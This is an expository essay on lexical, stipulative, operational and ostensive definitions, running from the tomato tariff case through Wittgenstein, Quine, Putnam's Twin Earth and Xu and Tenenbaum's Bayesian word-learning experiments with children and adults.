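# Defining by Example and Defining by Stipulation: What Definitions Can and Cannot Settle

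## What kinds of definition are there, and what is each for?

A definition explains what a word means or sets what it will mean. There are several ways to give one. A parent who holds up a crayon and says "yellow" defines the word by pointing at an example. A lawyer who writes into a contract that "working day" means Monday to Friday defines the phrase by setting a rule for its use. People often turn to definitions to settle a disagreement. Whether a definition can settle it depends on what the disagreement is about, and an American customs case of the 1890s shows how many things a disagreement can be about.

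In 1886 a family of importers named Nix brought tomatoes from the West Indies into New York. Under the Tariff Act of 1883, importers paid a duty of ten per cent on vegetables and nothing on fruit. Edward Hedden, the collector of the port, charged them the vegetable duty. They paid under protest and sued to get the money back, but lost in the US Supreme Court in 1893 (*Nix v. Hedden*).

The evidence at trial came almost entirely from dictionaries. The importers' lawyer read out definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables" and asked two men, each with thirty years in the produce business, whether the trade used the words in any special sense. Neither thought it did. Hedden's lawyer then read out the entries for "pea", "eggplant", "cucumber", "squash" and "pepper", which are all botanically fruits but used as vegetables in cooking. The importers' lawyer responded with the entries for "potato", "turnip",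 "parsnip", "cauliflower", "cabbage", "carrot" and "bean".

Justice Horace Gray granted in half a sentence that the tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine, but he ruled for Hedden. Since "fruit" and "vegetable" had no special meaning in trade, he gave them their ordinary meaning, and ordinary people call tomatoes vegetables because they eat them with the soup, fish or meat and not as dessert. He admitted dictionaries only as "aids to the memory and understanding of the court". *Cabinet* magazine reprinted his opinion in 2006 under the title *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!*.

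Nobody in the courtroom was mistaken about tomatoes. "Is a tomato a fruit?" runs together three questions, and so does any question of the form "Is X a K?":

- What is X like? A tomato contains seeds, grows on a vine and goes well with fish. Botanists and cooks can agree on all of this.
- How do people use the word K? The evidence here is the speech and writing of some group at some time. Gray's group was the people who bought and sold provisions.
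- What should K mean for the purpose at hand? The answer depends on what the classification is for, so facts about tomatoes and facts about English do not settle it by themselves.

Gray's ruling rests on a choice, although he presented it as an answer to the question about usage. A judge who reads undefined words in a statute in their ordinary sense is following a policy about what such words should mean. The policy is sensible and long settled, but it can't be derived from facts about tomatoes.

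European legislators have made the choice explicitly. *Council Directive 2001/113/EC* (2001), the law on jams, jellies and marmalades, defines jam as a gelled mixture of sugars, water and the pulp or purée of fruit, and reserves the name "jam" for products of that description. An annex adds that, for the purposes of the directive, tomatoes, carrots, sweet potatoes, cucumbers and the edible parts of rhubarb stalks count as fruit. This clause stipulates a meaning for "fruit" rather than reporting a fact about carrots. Without it, a maker of carrot jam could not have sold it as jam. The directive does not contradict *Nix* either, since the two texts settle what "fruit" means for different purposes.

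David Hitchcock's practical guide *Definition* follows the philosopher Robert Ennis in distinguishing three things a person may be doing when defining a term: reporting what it means, stipulating how to take it in some context, and advocating a position on an issue. Reporting answers the question about usage, while stipulating and advocating are two ways of answering the question about purpose. A single sentence can do more than one of these, as when someone who insists that marriage is by definition a union of a man and a woman, in Hitchcock's example, may be both reporting a usage and taking a side. None of the three acts establishes what X is like, which requires examining X itself.

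### Five kinds of definition and their standards

Whether a definition is good depends on what its author wanted from it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), for example, a boundary commission wants a definition to be precise, a lexicographer wants it to be accurate, and a mathematician wants it to be fruitful. Five kinds of definition matter most here.

A lexical definition, such as one in a dictionary, reports how people already use a word, and the report can be true or false. Norman Swartz's *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (1997) gives an example of a false one from a good dictionary. The 1974 edition of *Webster's New Collegiate* defines "masseur" as a man who practises massage and physiotherapy, which is too narrow because many masseurs do no physiotherapy. The same edition defines "masseuse" as a female masseur, which is inconsistent with defining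 a masseur as a man. A lexical definition should match usage even when usage is imprecise. "Hill" is a vague word, so an entry that gave an exact minimum height would be inaccurate.

In a stipulative definition, the speaker sets what a word will mean from now on, whatever it meant before. Hitchcock takes an example from the FBI, which collects crime figures from some 17,000 police agencies working under more than fifty criminal codes. So that every agency counts the same way, the bureau defines criminal homicide for its own statistics as the wilful killing of one human being by another, then applies the definition to test cases. A man killed by being knocked through a second-floor window in a fight counts, even if the police arrest nobody, but a suicide does not. A state law that draws the line elsewhere would not make the definition wrong, because the bureau is not describing state law.

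A stipulation need not follow past usage, but it must at least be consistent with the language it joins, and logicians have developed formal criteria for this. Swartz imagines someone who defines a "ramanda" as a house without walls, in a language where "house" already means a roofed dwelling with four walls. Saying that Jim has built a ramanda then implies that his building both has and lacks walls. The speaker must also keep to the stipulated meaning. Swartz notes that writers who announce a narrow sense for a familiar word such as "democracy" or "perception" often slip back into the ordinary sense within a few pages.

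Explication lies between reporting and stipulating. The definer takes a vague word that people already use, keeps the uses that matter, and decides the rest. In the early 1970s the state of Iowa planned to prosecute people who released "objectionable odors", and its air-pollution commissioners had to decide which odors counted. By Swartz's account, taken from *Time*, they settled on a smell that lasts more than three hours, occurs more than once in three months, and offends 30 per cent of at least thirty randomly chosen residents. (Swartz files this under "precising" definitions, but the procedure is the same.) Nobody had meant exactly that by the phrase. But a rule that allowed the stench of a rendering plant and prohibited the smell of a bakery would not have captured what people meant by it at all, so usage still partly constrains the definition.

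The ordered pair in mathematics is a purer case of explication. An ordered pair is two things taken in a definite order, so ⟨1, 2⟩ and ⟨2, 1⟩ are different pairs. Sets have no order, so {1, 2} and {2, 1} are the same set. Set theorists therefore define ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This makes ⟨1, 2⟩ the set {{1}, {1, 2}} and ⟨2, 1⟩ the different set {{2}, {1, 2}}. In general, two pairs are identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match, which is all mathematicians need from the notion. The definition also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which nobody had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this oddity as harmless because an explication has to preserve a word's function but not the rest of its old meaning. An explication is therefore judged by its usefulness for a purpose, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who gave explication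 its name, drew up criteria for judging it.

An operational definition ties a word to a test or measurement that decides whether the word applies. In Hitchcock's example, a shopper cannot cut open a melon in the supermarket, so a ripe cantaloupe is defined as one that passes a combination of smelling, shaking and pressing. Hitchcock judges such a definition by its validity, meaning whether the test picks out the things people already called ripe. One can check this by testing several melons and then cutting them open.

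That check assumes that ripeness is different from the shopper's test for it. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who proposed in 1927 to rebuild physics on operational definitions, denied that length is different from the way it is measured. In Swartz's summary, Bridgman held that there are as many properties as there are ways of measuring, so length measured by ruler and length measured by sonar are two properties. This creates a problem when a psychologist defines intelligence as just the score on a particular test. A colleague with a different test is then measuring something else, so neither can call the other's test inaccurate, and they have no reason to expect the scores to agree. Swartz concludes that careful researchers avoid operational definitions. Hitchcock is more accepting of them, and points out that natural scientists in effect produce them whenever they specify how to measure a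 variable. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Swartz is attacking the claim that the test is the whole meaning, which Hitchcock never makes.

Ostensive definition, finally, is explanation by pointing, as with the crayon. The teacher must point at something the word applies to, and the learner must be able to tell which feature is relevant, so Hitchcock recommends a row of crayons that differ only in colour. A good ostensive definition enables the learner to classify new things correctly. The method requires an example to point at. Swartz, writing in southern British Columbia, had no icebergs nearby, and nobody can point at a living passenger pigeon because the last one died in 1914.

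The five kinds overlap. For example, "Let one foot be the present length of that rod" points to an object, sets a rule and makes a vague older unit precise.

### Extension, intension and essence

A definition by example shows the learner some of the things a word applies to, while a definition by rule states the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply. The full set of things a word applies to is its extension, and the condition is its intension. The extension of "horse", for example, is the set of all past, present and future horses.

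The standard way to state an intension is to give necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if nothing counts without it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. A triangle must lie in a plane, be closed, have three sides and have straight sides. Each of these conditions is necessary, but none is sufficient without the others (a hexagon is closed and lies in a plane), while all four together are sufficient. Adding a condition can shrink the extension or leave it unchanged but never enlarge it, so a definer adds conditions when a definition includes too much and drops them when it excludes too much. Swartz tries this on "religion", where "a specific system of belief" is too broad because it would include any political creed, and "a specific system of monotheistic beliefs" is too narrow because it excludes Hinduism and Buddhism. Some words may have no set of conditions that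 fits them exactly, and Ludwig Wittgenstein thought "game" was one of them.

Given the facts, an intension determines an extension, but an extension doesn't determine an intension. If all crows are black, "crow" and "black crow" apply to the same birds but state different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore distinguishes three grades of adequacy for definitions that report meaning. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and adequate in sense only if it also captures what the word means. Defining George Washington as "the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, because someone else could have held the office. "Water is H₂O" is also intensionally adequate, on the widely held view that nothing with another composition could be water. But it isn't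 adequate in sense, because people understood the word "water" before they knew any chemistry.

In his *Essay*, John Locke distinguished nominal essence from real essence. The nominal essence of gold is the complex idea that the word stands for, say a body that is yellow, of a certain weight, malleable, fusible and fixed (it does not boil away in the fire). Its real essence is "the constitution of the insensible parts", the hidden structure on which these properties depend, which chemists would now describe in terms of atoms with 79 protons. Roughly, a lexicographer looks for nominal essences and a chemist for real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests distinguishing the two kinds of definition by method instead, so that we find a nominal definition by investigating how the word is used and a real definition by investigating the things themselves. This is because a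 zoologist can give a real definition of "tiger" without describing the tiger's minute parts.

### What philosophers dispute about definitions

Swartz holds that we define terms and never the things they refer to, so on this view there are no real definitions. "Pound" is a unit of weight in North America and also a unit of money in England, and a person who asks which of these it really means is confused. On the same view, chemists discovered a chemical fact about gold, and using that fact to define the word "gold" was a separate step that speakers could have declined to take.

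On the opposing view, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, a correct definition reveals what a thing is. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen are among its recent defenders. They can say that a metal that matched Locke's whole list but had a different inner structure would not be gold, however many jewellers called it that. They can also argue that the better definition explains more. A chemist can derive from the composition of water that burning methane produces it, but not from "the colourless liquid that falls as rain". Hitchcock accepts that definitions of this sort are valuable in a scientific theory but doubts that they state essences. A triangle can be defined as a plane figure bounded by three straight lines or as a straight-sided plane figure with three interior angles. Both definitions fix the same figures, and it is hard to see what would make one of them the essence. He is equally doubtful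 about finding the important attributes of a wren or a pencil.

People who hold a third view care less about essences than about consequences. Someone drafting a labour survey, for example, must decide who counts as unemployed, and the published rate depends on that decision. In 1986 Brian Dickson, then chief justice of Canada, wrote that "liberty" in the country's Charter of Rights and Freedoms did not mean unconstrained freedom. A writer in the *Vancouver Sun* objected in 2010 that the dictionary contradicted him. Swartz replies that dictionaries are not designed to settle how far a citizen's freedom extends. On this third view, Dickson was making a decision that needed its own reasons, which no report of how people use the word could have supplied.

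Each side tends to argue from the words that suit it. "Pound" looks like a mere label, "gold" seems to name something with a nature of its own, and defining "liberty" looks like making a decision. Other words, such as "cause", are harder to place. Swartz asks whether a failure to act can be a cause, as when a gardener neglects the plants and they die. Students tend to answer that it depends on how one defines "cause". He then asks where one would find that definition, and how one would choose between two philosophers who offered different ones. He thinks the definition comes last, after a long argument over cases like the gardener's.

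## How can pointing at an example fix what a word means?

A dictionary explains words by means of other words, so it is useful only to someone who already knows some of them. Someone who knew none could keep looking up the words in each definition, but would eventually come back to a word they had already looked up. Bertrand Russell concluded in *Human Knowledge* (1948) that verbal definitions, traced back far enough, must end in words that people learn by ostension, that is, by being shown examples. In the same passage, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that the terms of an empirical science must depend on words whose examples we perceive. According to Smith (1984), this is why Russell wanted the basic vocabulary of such a science to keep words like "this", which refer to different things on different occasions.

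Russell illustrates ostension with a traveller who speaks no French and survives a shipwreck off Normandy. He walks hungry into a farmhouse, sees bread on the table and points at it with a questioning look. The farmer says "pain". The traveller guesses that this is the French word for bread, and becomes more confident when the farmer does not repeat the word for other foods.

### How many words a dictionary needs

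In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) worked out how many words in each of four English dictionaries someone would have to learn this way before they could learn the rest from definitions.

An invented dictionary with five entries shows the method. It defines "big" as "large", "large" as "big", "person" as "human", "human" as "person", and "giant" as "big person". No definition uses "giant", so a learner doesn't need it to understand the other words. Those four words form two loops, and a learner who knows neither word in a loop can't learn either from the dictionary. Knowing one word from each loop is enough to learn the rest. Someone who knows "big" and "human" can work out "large" and "person", and then "giant". Starting with "large" and "person" works too.

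Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues drew an arrow to each word from every word in its definition. They repeatedly removed words that no remaining definition used, and called what was left the kernel. They then looked for the smallest set of words that included at least one from every loop of arrows.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest set that defines the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
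| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

The smallest sets contain about 1.5 per cent of the words or slightly less. For the two larger dictionaries, the sets found are only close to the smallest, because finding the true minimum takes too much computing. The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries, which are meant for people with limited English, aimed to define everything with 2,000 common words but did not quite manage it. The graphs suggest that fewer than 500 would be enough, but only with long chains of definitions. A couple of words in Merriam-Webster are fourteen steps away from the kernel.

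These figures support Russell's claim that some words need a source of meaning other than definition. But they don't identify which words, since each dictionary has a huge number of equally small sets, just as the invented one has four. The team assumed that people learn such words from experience, by sorting things and finding out whether they sorted correctly. The graphs don't test that assumption, so they don't show that people learn the words through pointing. The team also ignored word order, used only the first meaning of each word, and left out words such as "if" and "not". A learner needs "not" to follow many definitions, and it is hard to see what a teacher could point at to explain it.

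### Wittgenstein's nuts

Russell's traveller in Normandy already knows what bread is, that foods have names and that he can ask for a name with a questioning look. A child learning its first words knows much less. Wittgenstein (1953) begins *Philosophical Investigations* with a passage in which St Augustine recalls learning to speak by watching his elders name things and move towards them. Wittgenstein objects that Augustine describes the child as if it were a visitor to a foreign country who already has a language, but not the local one.

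The best-known example in *Philosophical Investigations* is a teacher who points at two nuts and says "That is called 'two'". Wittgenstein calls this definition perfectly exact, yet the learner may take "two" to be the name of this particular group of nuts. If the teacher instead wants to name the group, the learner may take the name for a number. A learner could even take a person's name for the name of a colour, a race or a point of the compass.

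The teacher can try to prevent the mistake by saying "This *number* is called 'two'". That helps only a learner who understands "number", and if the teacher explains "number" in words, Russell's chain of definitions starts again. In Wittgenstein's view, the learner needs to know already what kind of role the word has. Someone who knows the rules of chess but has never seen a set can learn which piece is the king from "This is the king", but the sentence doesn't help someone who doesn't know what a piece in a game is. A person can have this background without being able to state any rules, since some people learn board games by watching others play.

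Wittgenstein considers the objection that the learner needs none of this and only has to guess whether the teacher means the colour, the shape or the number. He responds by asking what it is to mean one of these and not another. He asks the reader to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, then at its colour. People may attend to a shape by tracing the outline with a finger or screwing up their eyes, but they do not always do such things. Even a learner who had exactly the teacher's experiences while hearing the word "circle" could go on to apply it to the wrong things. We find out how someone has understood a definition by watching how they use the word afterwards.

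So an ostensive definition works once the learner knows what role the word will play. Children learning their first words don't yet know this, and Wittgenstein's answer is that they learn through training. He imagines a tribe whose whole language consists of a builder's calls for blocks, pillars, slabs and beams. The tribe's children learn to fetch the right stone at each call, and adults point at the stones while teaching them. He calls this "ostensive teaching" rather than ostensive definition, because the children cannot yet ask what anything is called. With different training, the same pointing would have led to a different understanding. For example, children trained to keep away from a slab at the word "slab" would have learned the word as a warning.

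This is a serious objection to Russell's view that pointing is the foundation for the rest of language, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, nothing in the logic of ostension supports that view. It is a much weaker objection to pointing itself, because in ordinary life the situation usually leaves only one interpretation. In the entry's example, someone looks at a branch and says "Let the insect on that branch be called 'Charlie'". There may be dozens of insects on the branch, but if all except one are too small to see, the name still attaches to the visible one because perception has already narrowed the choice.

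### Quine's rabbit

W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) contains an example that resembles the two nuts but supports a much stronger conclusion. A linguist is studying a language that no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist naturally writes down "rabbit". But as Williams (2008) summarises the argument in *Gavagai again*, the word could instead apply to brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to rabbit parts still attached to the rabbit. The choice makes no significant difference to which sentences are true. More pointing will not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a slice of its life and at one of its parts.

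The linguist might point at the rabbit's ear, then at its tail, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal, because an ear and a tail are different parts. But she can ask this only after deciding which local expression means "the same as". If that expression instead means "belongs to the same animal as", a speaker who used "gavagai" for rabbit parts would also say yes. Each further question depends on another translation, and Quine argues that the linguist can always adjust the translations together so that they still fit everything the speaker does.

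Wittgenstein claims that one act of pointing allows several interpretations and that later use can show which one the learner adopted. A child who took "two" to be the name of the nuts being pointed at will go wrong when first asked for two apples. Quine claims that several interpretations survive even after we have observed all possible use, and he concludes that there is no fact about which of them is right, which is his thesis of indeterminacy. A person who took "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part and adjusted the rest of the language to match would never pick out the wrong animal.

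One can therefore accept what Wittgenstein says about ostension and still reject Quine's claim that reference is indeterminate. Critics dispute Quine's inference from "behaviour doesn't settle what the word refers to" to "nothing does". He made it because he thought that a language has no meanings beyond those that people can learn from one another's observable behaviour. A critic who thinks that causal links between words and things also help to fix reference has no reason to accept the inference. In practice, someone teaching a word needs to worry only about ambiguity that leads to mistakes.

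### A definition with two blanks

The Polish logician Janina Kotarbińska described exactly what such a teacher supplies and what the learner has to add. In *On Ostensive Definitions* (1959), she argued that "This is N" is shorthand for something like:

> x is N if and only if x is, in respect R and to degree D, like A and B and not like K and L.

A and B are the examples, and K and L are the counterexamples. The definition does not state in what respect (R) a new thing must resemble the examples, or how closely (D). It therefore gives only part of the criterion for using the word, and the learner has to find the rest.

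Suppose a teacher explains "turquoise" by showing a learner a turquoise mug and a turquoise scarf as examples, and a green mug and a blue scarf as counterexamples. The two examples differ in shape and material, so the word is unlikely to stand for either. The green mug confirms this, because it has the same shape as the turquoise mug but isn't turquoise. Colour is the obvious remaining possibility. Instructions can also eliminate possibilities, and Kotarbińska points out that some eliminate more than others. "Smell it" leaves only smells, whereas "touch it" leaves temperature, texture, shape and firmness.

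The degree is harder to settle. If a certain shade is too far from the turquoise mug to count, then any shade farther away in the same direction is also too far. By the same reasoning, a shade closer to the mug than one the teacher has already accepted must count. Between the last accepted shade and the first rejected one, the definition is silent. More examples and counterexamples can shrink this gap, but the learner still has to generalise from them. (How people actually do so is a matter for experiments, and some of these suggest that infants Walentukiewicz (2019), in *Basic Concepts*, discusses can group cats or chairs together months before they speak.)

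The procedure also assumes that the blanks can be filled, meaning that the examples resemble one another and differ from the counterexamples in some respect and to some degree. Kotarbińska treats this as a factual assumption behind the definition, and it can be false. For example, a colour-blind teacher might present a red scarf and a green one as examples of a single colour, and a learner with normal sight would not see a colour they share.

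Walentukiewicz describes a related form, in which several statements of the type "This is N" come with a rule for applying "N" to things the teacher has not shown. In the turquoise case, the learner works out the rule from features that both people can see, but some words seem to depend on features that neither can see.

### Water and Twin Earth

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that words such as "water", "gold" and "tiger" apply to things that share the inner nature of the samples. "Water" applies to whatever has the same nature as this stuff in the lakes and rivers, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. A description such as "the clear liquid that falls as rain" may help fix what the word refers to (Kripke made a similar point about names introduced by stipulation), but it does not give the word's meaning, so investigation can overturn it.

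Until the late eighteenth century, educated Europeans commonly thought that water was an element. On the Kripke–Putnam view, chemists then discovered that water is a compound, and that people had held a false belief about the stuff they were already talking about. If "water" had meant "the element that falls as rain", chemists would have discovered instead that there was no such thing as water. Kripke also argued that even the yellowness of gold could turn out to be an optical illusion. He required only that the word apply to the substance that almost all the samples are made of, so a few lumps of fool's gold among them would not change what "gold" refers to.

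Putnam (1973) defended the view with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is a planet like Earth in almost every way, and its inhabitants use the word "water" for the liquid in their oceans. That liquid has a long, complicated formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, only a chemical analysis can distinguish it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets, and would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

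In 1750, nobody on either planet could have done the analysis. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would both have believed that water quenches thirst and falls as rain, and all their experiences of it would have matched. Putnam argues that the first man's word still applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, just as their words do today, because each was talking about the stuff around him. Two people can therefore be in the same state of mind and use words with different extensions.

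Philosophers traditionally tended to hold that a speaker understands a word by having its intension in mind, and that the intension determines the extension. If Putnam is right about 1750, at least one of these claims is false. He kept the principle that meaning determines extension and gave up the idea that meaning is wholly in the speaker's mind.

Putnam holds that when someone points at a glass and says "This is water", the word is tied to the liquid actually in the glass, and applies in any possible situation only to the same liquid. If "water" instead meant whatever liquid fills the lakes, XYZ would be water in a world where it filled them. He adds that the speaker takes for granted that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people call water. If it turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the definition.

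Not every word works this way. Someone might explain "vegetable" by pointing at a carrot, a cabbage and a pea. A root, a head of leaves and a seed share no inner nature that a tomato lacks, so no botanical discovery could have settled the Nix family's tariff dispute. In other cases the samples turn out to have two natures. "Jade" covers two chemically different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on using the word for both after mineralogists told them apart. Speakers could have kept the name for only one of the minerals without getting the chemistry wrong.

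Some people also think that XYZ is water. Baker (2005), who sides with Putnam, suggests that they think this because XYZ looks and tastes the same as water. A thirsty person would have little reason to care about the difference. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) said he would always translate the Twin Earth word as "water", but whether he added a footnote about XYZ, and whether he counted the two words as having the same meaning, would depend on why he was translating. That is a considerable concession to people who think XYZ is water, because it makes sameness of meaning depend partly on the translator's purpose. But it doesn't undermine the claim that chemists can discover things about water that no speaker had in mind.

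### The qua problem

"The same nature as this" picks out a single kind only if the sample has one relevant nature. But a tiger is also a cat, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal, and it may be a Siberian tiger as well. Each of these is a real kind that biologists can investigate, so pointing at a tiger and introducing a word for things of its kind doesn't settle which kind the word names. For the word to mean "tiger", the speaker must name the animal *as* a tiger and not *as* a mammal. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as".

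Showing the learner more tigers cannot settle which kind the word names. A Bengal tiger would rule out "Siberian tiger", but no number of tigers will rule out "mammal", because every tiger is a mammal. A lion offered as a counterexample would rule it out. But the first person to use the word may not have any counterexamples in mind, and the theory was supposed to explain how the word could refer to a kind whose boundaries nobody yet knew.

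Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny replied in *Language and Reality* (1987) by giving descriptions a limited role again. A person who introduces a word from a sample always thinks of the sample in some way, even if only as whatever causes the appearance and behaviour they have noticed. This thought determines which of the sample's natures is relevant. If the speaker has noticed an animal's stripes, size and way of hunting, the relevant nature is the one responsible for those features, not the one all mammals share. To give an individual a name, the speaker has to think of it as belonging to some broad category such as "animal", and the attempt fails if the supposed animal was really a shadow.

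Their reply keeps most of what made the Kripke–Putnam view attractive. The speaker's description can contain very little detail, and most of their other beliefs about tigers can be wrong. But it also means that investigation cannot overturn all of the speaker's beliefs, because the thought they used to pick out the tigers' nature has to be roughly correct.

Pointing at samples may also fail to select just one nature. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms weigh about twice as much as ordinary ones. It looks like ordinary water, but ice made from it sinks in a glass of tap water, and animals that drink little else die. Chemists know how the two liquids resemble each other and how they differ, but that doesn't settle whether heavy water is the same liquid as the samples in our lakes. The answer depends on how close the resemblance has to be, which is Kotarbińska's second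 blank. The original pointing didn't fill that blank, and nothing in the samples does either.

Devitt and Sterelny's proposal has another problem, which they recognised. The speaker's thin description uses concepts such as "animal" and "cause", which must get their content from somewhere. If they get it from further descriptions, the regress that Russell wanted to stop by pointing begins again. The proposal therefore requires some concepts that get their content from the world without any description, and the theory of naming from samples does not explain how they do.

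## How do people and machines get from a few examples to a concept?

A teacher can say "tiger" while pointing at any number of tigers, and the word could still mean "mammal". Small children still learn animal names, usually from a few examples and often without anyone showing them what a name excludes. They must bring something to the task that the examples don't contain. Psychologists have tried to find out what it is by teaching children invented words.

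### What children assume about a new word

In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults with an unfamiliar wooden toy that they called a "dax". According to Scientific American, the researcher then held up seven more toys one by one and asked, "Is this a dax?" Some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and others matched it in size and texture but had a different shape. Macmillan's *Shape bias*, a textbook figure adapted from the study, shows that the children most often accepted the toy with the dax's shape, even when its size or surface was different.

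Psychologists call this preference the shape bias. It fills the first of Kotarbińska's two blanks, the respect in which a new thing must resemble the examples. Smith and her colleagues later argued that children acquire the bias from the words they already know. Whether something counts as a cup depends mostly on its shape, so a child who has learned several words like "cup" has reason to attend to shape when learning a new word. On this account, the words a child already knows help determine what a new act of pointing means.

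*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) reviews experiments that found other assumptions of this kind. Three-year-olds who heard a new word for a German shepherd extended it to a poodle more readily than to a bone, so they seem to expect a noun to cover things of the same kind rather than things that go together. They also took a new word to name a whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. A child who assumes this will never consider that a word might mean Quine's rabbit parts, but that doesn't prove rabbit parts are the wrong translation.

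Children also use what the speaker says and does. In one experiment, an adult pointed out two trays, one blue and one olive green, and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children worked out that "chromium" meant the green colour, and about half still remembered this roughly five weeks later. By eighteen months, when an adult looks into a bucket and says "Look, a fep!", a child will follow the adult's gaze and take the word to name whatever is in the bucket.

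These assumptions narrow the possible meanings of a word but still leave more than one. A child who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog" may assume that the word names a kind of whole animal, but it could still mean Dalmatian, dog, mammal or animal. One suggestion is that children expect a new noun to name a category of medium breadth, such as dogs or chairs, which psychologists call a basic-level category. That would give them the right meaning for "dog" but the wrong ones for "Dalmatian" and "animal", which children also learn.

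### Why three Dalmatians are better than one

Suppose someone calls a Dalmatian a "fep", and then uses the word for two more Dalmatians. Most people would begin to suspect that "fep" means "Dalmatian". But a learner who only eliminates meanings would learn nothing from the two extra dogs, since every meaning that fitted the first Dalmatian also fits them. Counting how often the word occurs with each feature doesn't help either, because every fep so far has been both a Dalmatian and a dog.

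Xu and Tenenbaum's explanation is that people notice a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant "dog", it would be odd for all three examples to be Dalmatians. If it meant "Dalmatian", nothing else could have happened. They express this in a rule for comparing possible meanings:

> posterior ∝ prior × (1/size)ⁿ

The prior is how probable the learner thought a meaning was before seeing any examples, and the posterior is how probable the learner thinks it is afterwards. The size is the number of things the word would apply to if it had that meaning, and *n* is the number of examples. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate meaning and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

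The fraction comes from assuming that the teacher picks examples at random from the things the word applies to. If the word applies to 100 things, the chance of picking any particular one is 1/100, and the chance of picking three particular ones in a row is (1/100)³. A meaning that excludes any of the examples gets a probability of zero.

In an example with invented numbers, a small world has 1,000 animals. Of these, 100 are dogs, and 10 of the dogs are Dalmatians. The learner strongly expects a new noun to mean something like "dog", so "dog" gets a prior of 0.90, while "Dalmatian" and "animal" get 0.05 each. After one Dalmatian, the right-hand side of the rule is 0.05 × 1/10 = 0.005 for "Dalmatian", 0.90 × 1/100 = 0.009 for "dog", and 0.05 × 1/1,000 = 0.00005 for "animal". These add up to 0.01405, so the probability of "dog" is 0.009/0.01405, or about 64 per cent.

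| Meaning of "fep" | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10 | 5% | 35.6% | 98.2% |
| Dog | 100 | 90% | 64.1% | 1.8% |
| Animal | 1,000 | 5% | 0.4% | about 0.0001% |

The change is so fast because there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians. Each new Dalmatian therefore multiplies the odds of "Dalmatian" against "dog" by ten. The odds start at 1 to 18, rise to 10 to 18 after one example, and reach 1,000 to 18 after three.

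To decide whether a Labrador is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include Labradors. The total is about 64 per cent after one Dalmatian and under 2 per cent after three. If the three examples had instead been a Dalmatian, a terrier and a mutt, they would have ruled out "Dalmatian" and left "dog" with a probability of more than 99.9 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the tigers, since a teacher explaining "mammal" would be very unlikely to show six tigers and nothing else. This explains how a learner can become confident of what a teacher means, but not how the first person to name tigers managed to mean tigers, which is the puzzle Devitt and Sterelny were working on.

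The prior also rules out most possible meanings before the learner sees any examples. The 1,000 animals in the imaginary world could form astronomically many groups, but the learner considered only three. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner who thought every possible group equally likely would never apply the word to anything new, because the rule favors small groups and the smallest group that fits contains only the examples. Wittgenstein's point about the two nuts therefore also holds in mathematical form, since examples can teach a word only to someone who already finds most of its possible meanings implausible.

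### Testing the rule on adults and children

Xu and Tenenbaum first tried the rule on 22 students from MIT and Stanford. The students helped a puppet called Mr. Frog, who speaks another language, pick out the objects he wanted. They saw one or three photographs labelled with a new word, then clicked on everything else they thought the word applied to in a set of 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles.

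The researchers used real toys with 36 three- and four-year-olds. The results went in the same direction but were much noisier. Choosing freely among 24 toys may have been too hard, and the Dalmatians, which came from a line of toys based on a popular film, seemed to interest some children for their own sake.

A third experiment, with another 36 children, fixed both problems. The experimenter replaced the Dalmatians with terriers, held up ten toys one at a time, and asked "Is this a fep?" In the one-example condition she named the same toy three times, so children shown one example heard the word as often as children shown three.

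This table gives the percentage of new objects that people accepted in the first and third experiments. The figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, so "other dogs" also stands for other peppers and other trucks.

| Examples shown | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
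| Three dogs of different breeds | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three different animals | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

(Xu and Tenenbaum print the children's 6 per cent as 5 per cent in one place.)

Children who heard "fep" three times for one terrier accepted 40 per cent of the other dogs, while children who heard it once for each of three terriers accepted about 6 per cent. The children apparently tracked how many different things had the name, not just how often they heard it. The adults' stronger tendency to generalise from one Dalmatian to all dogs may come from long experience of how nouns work.

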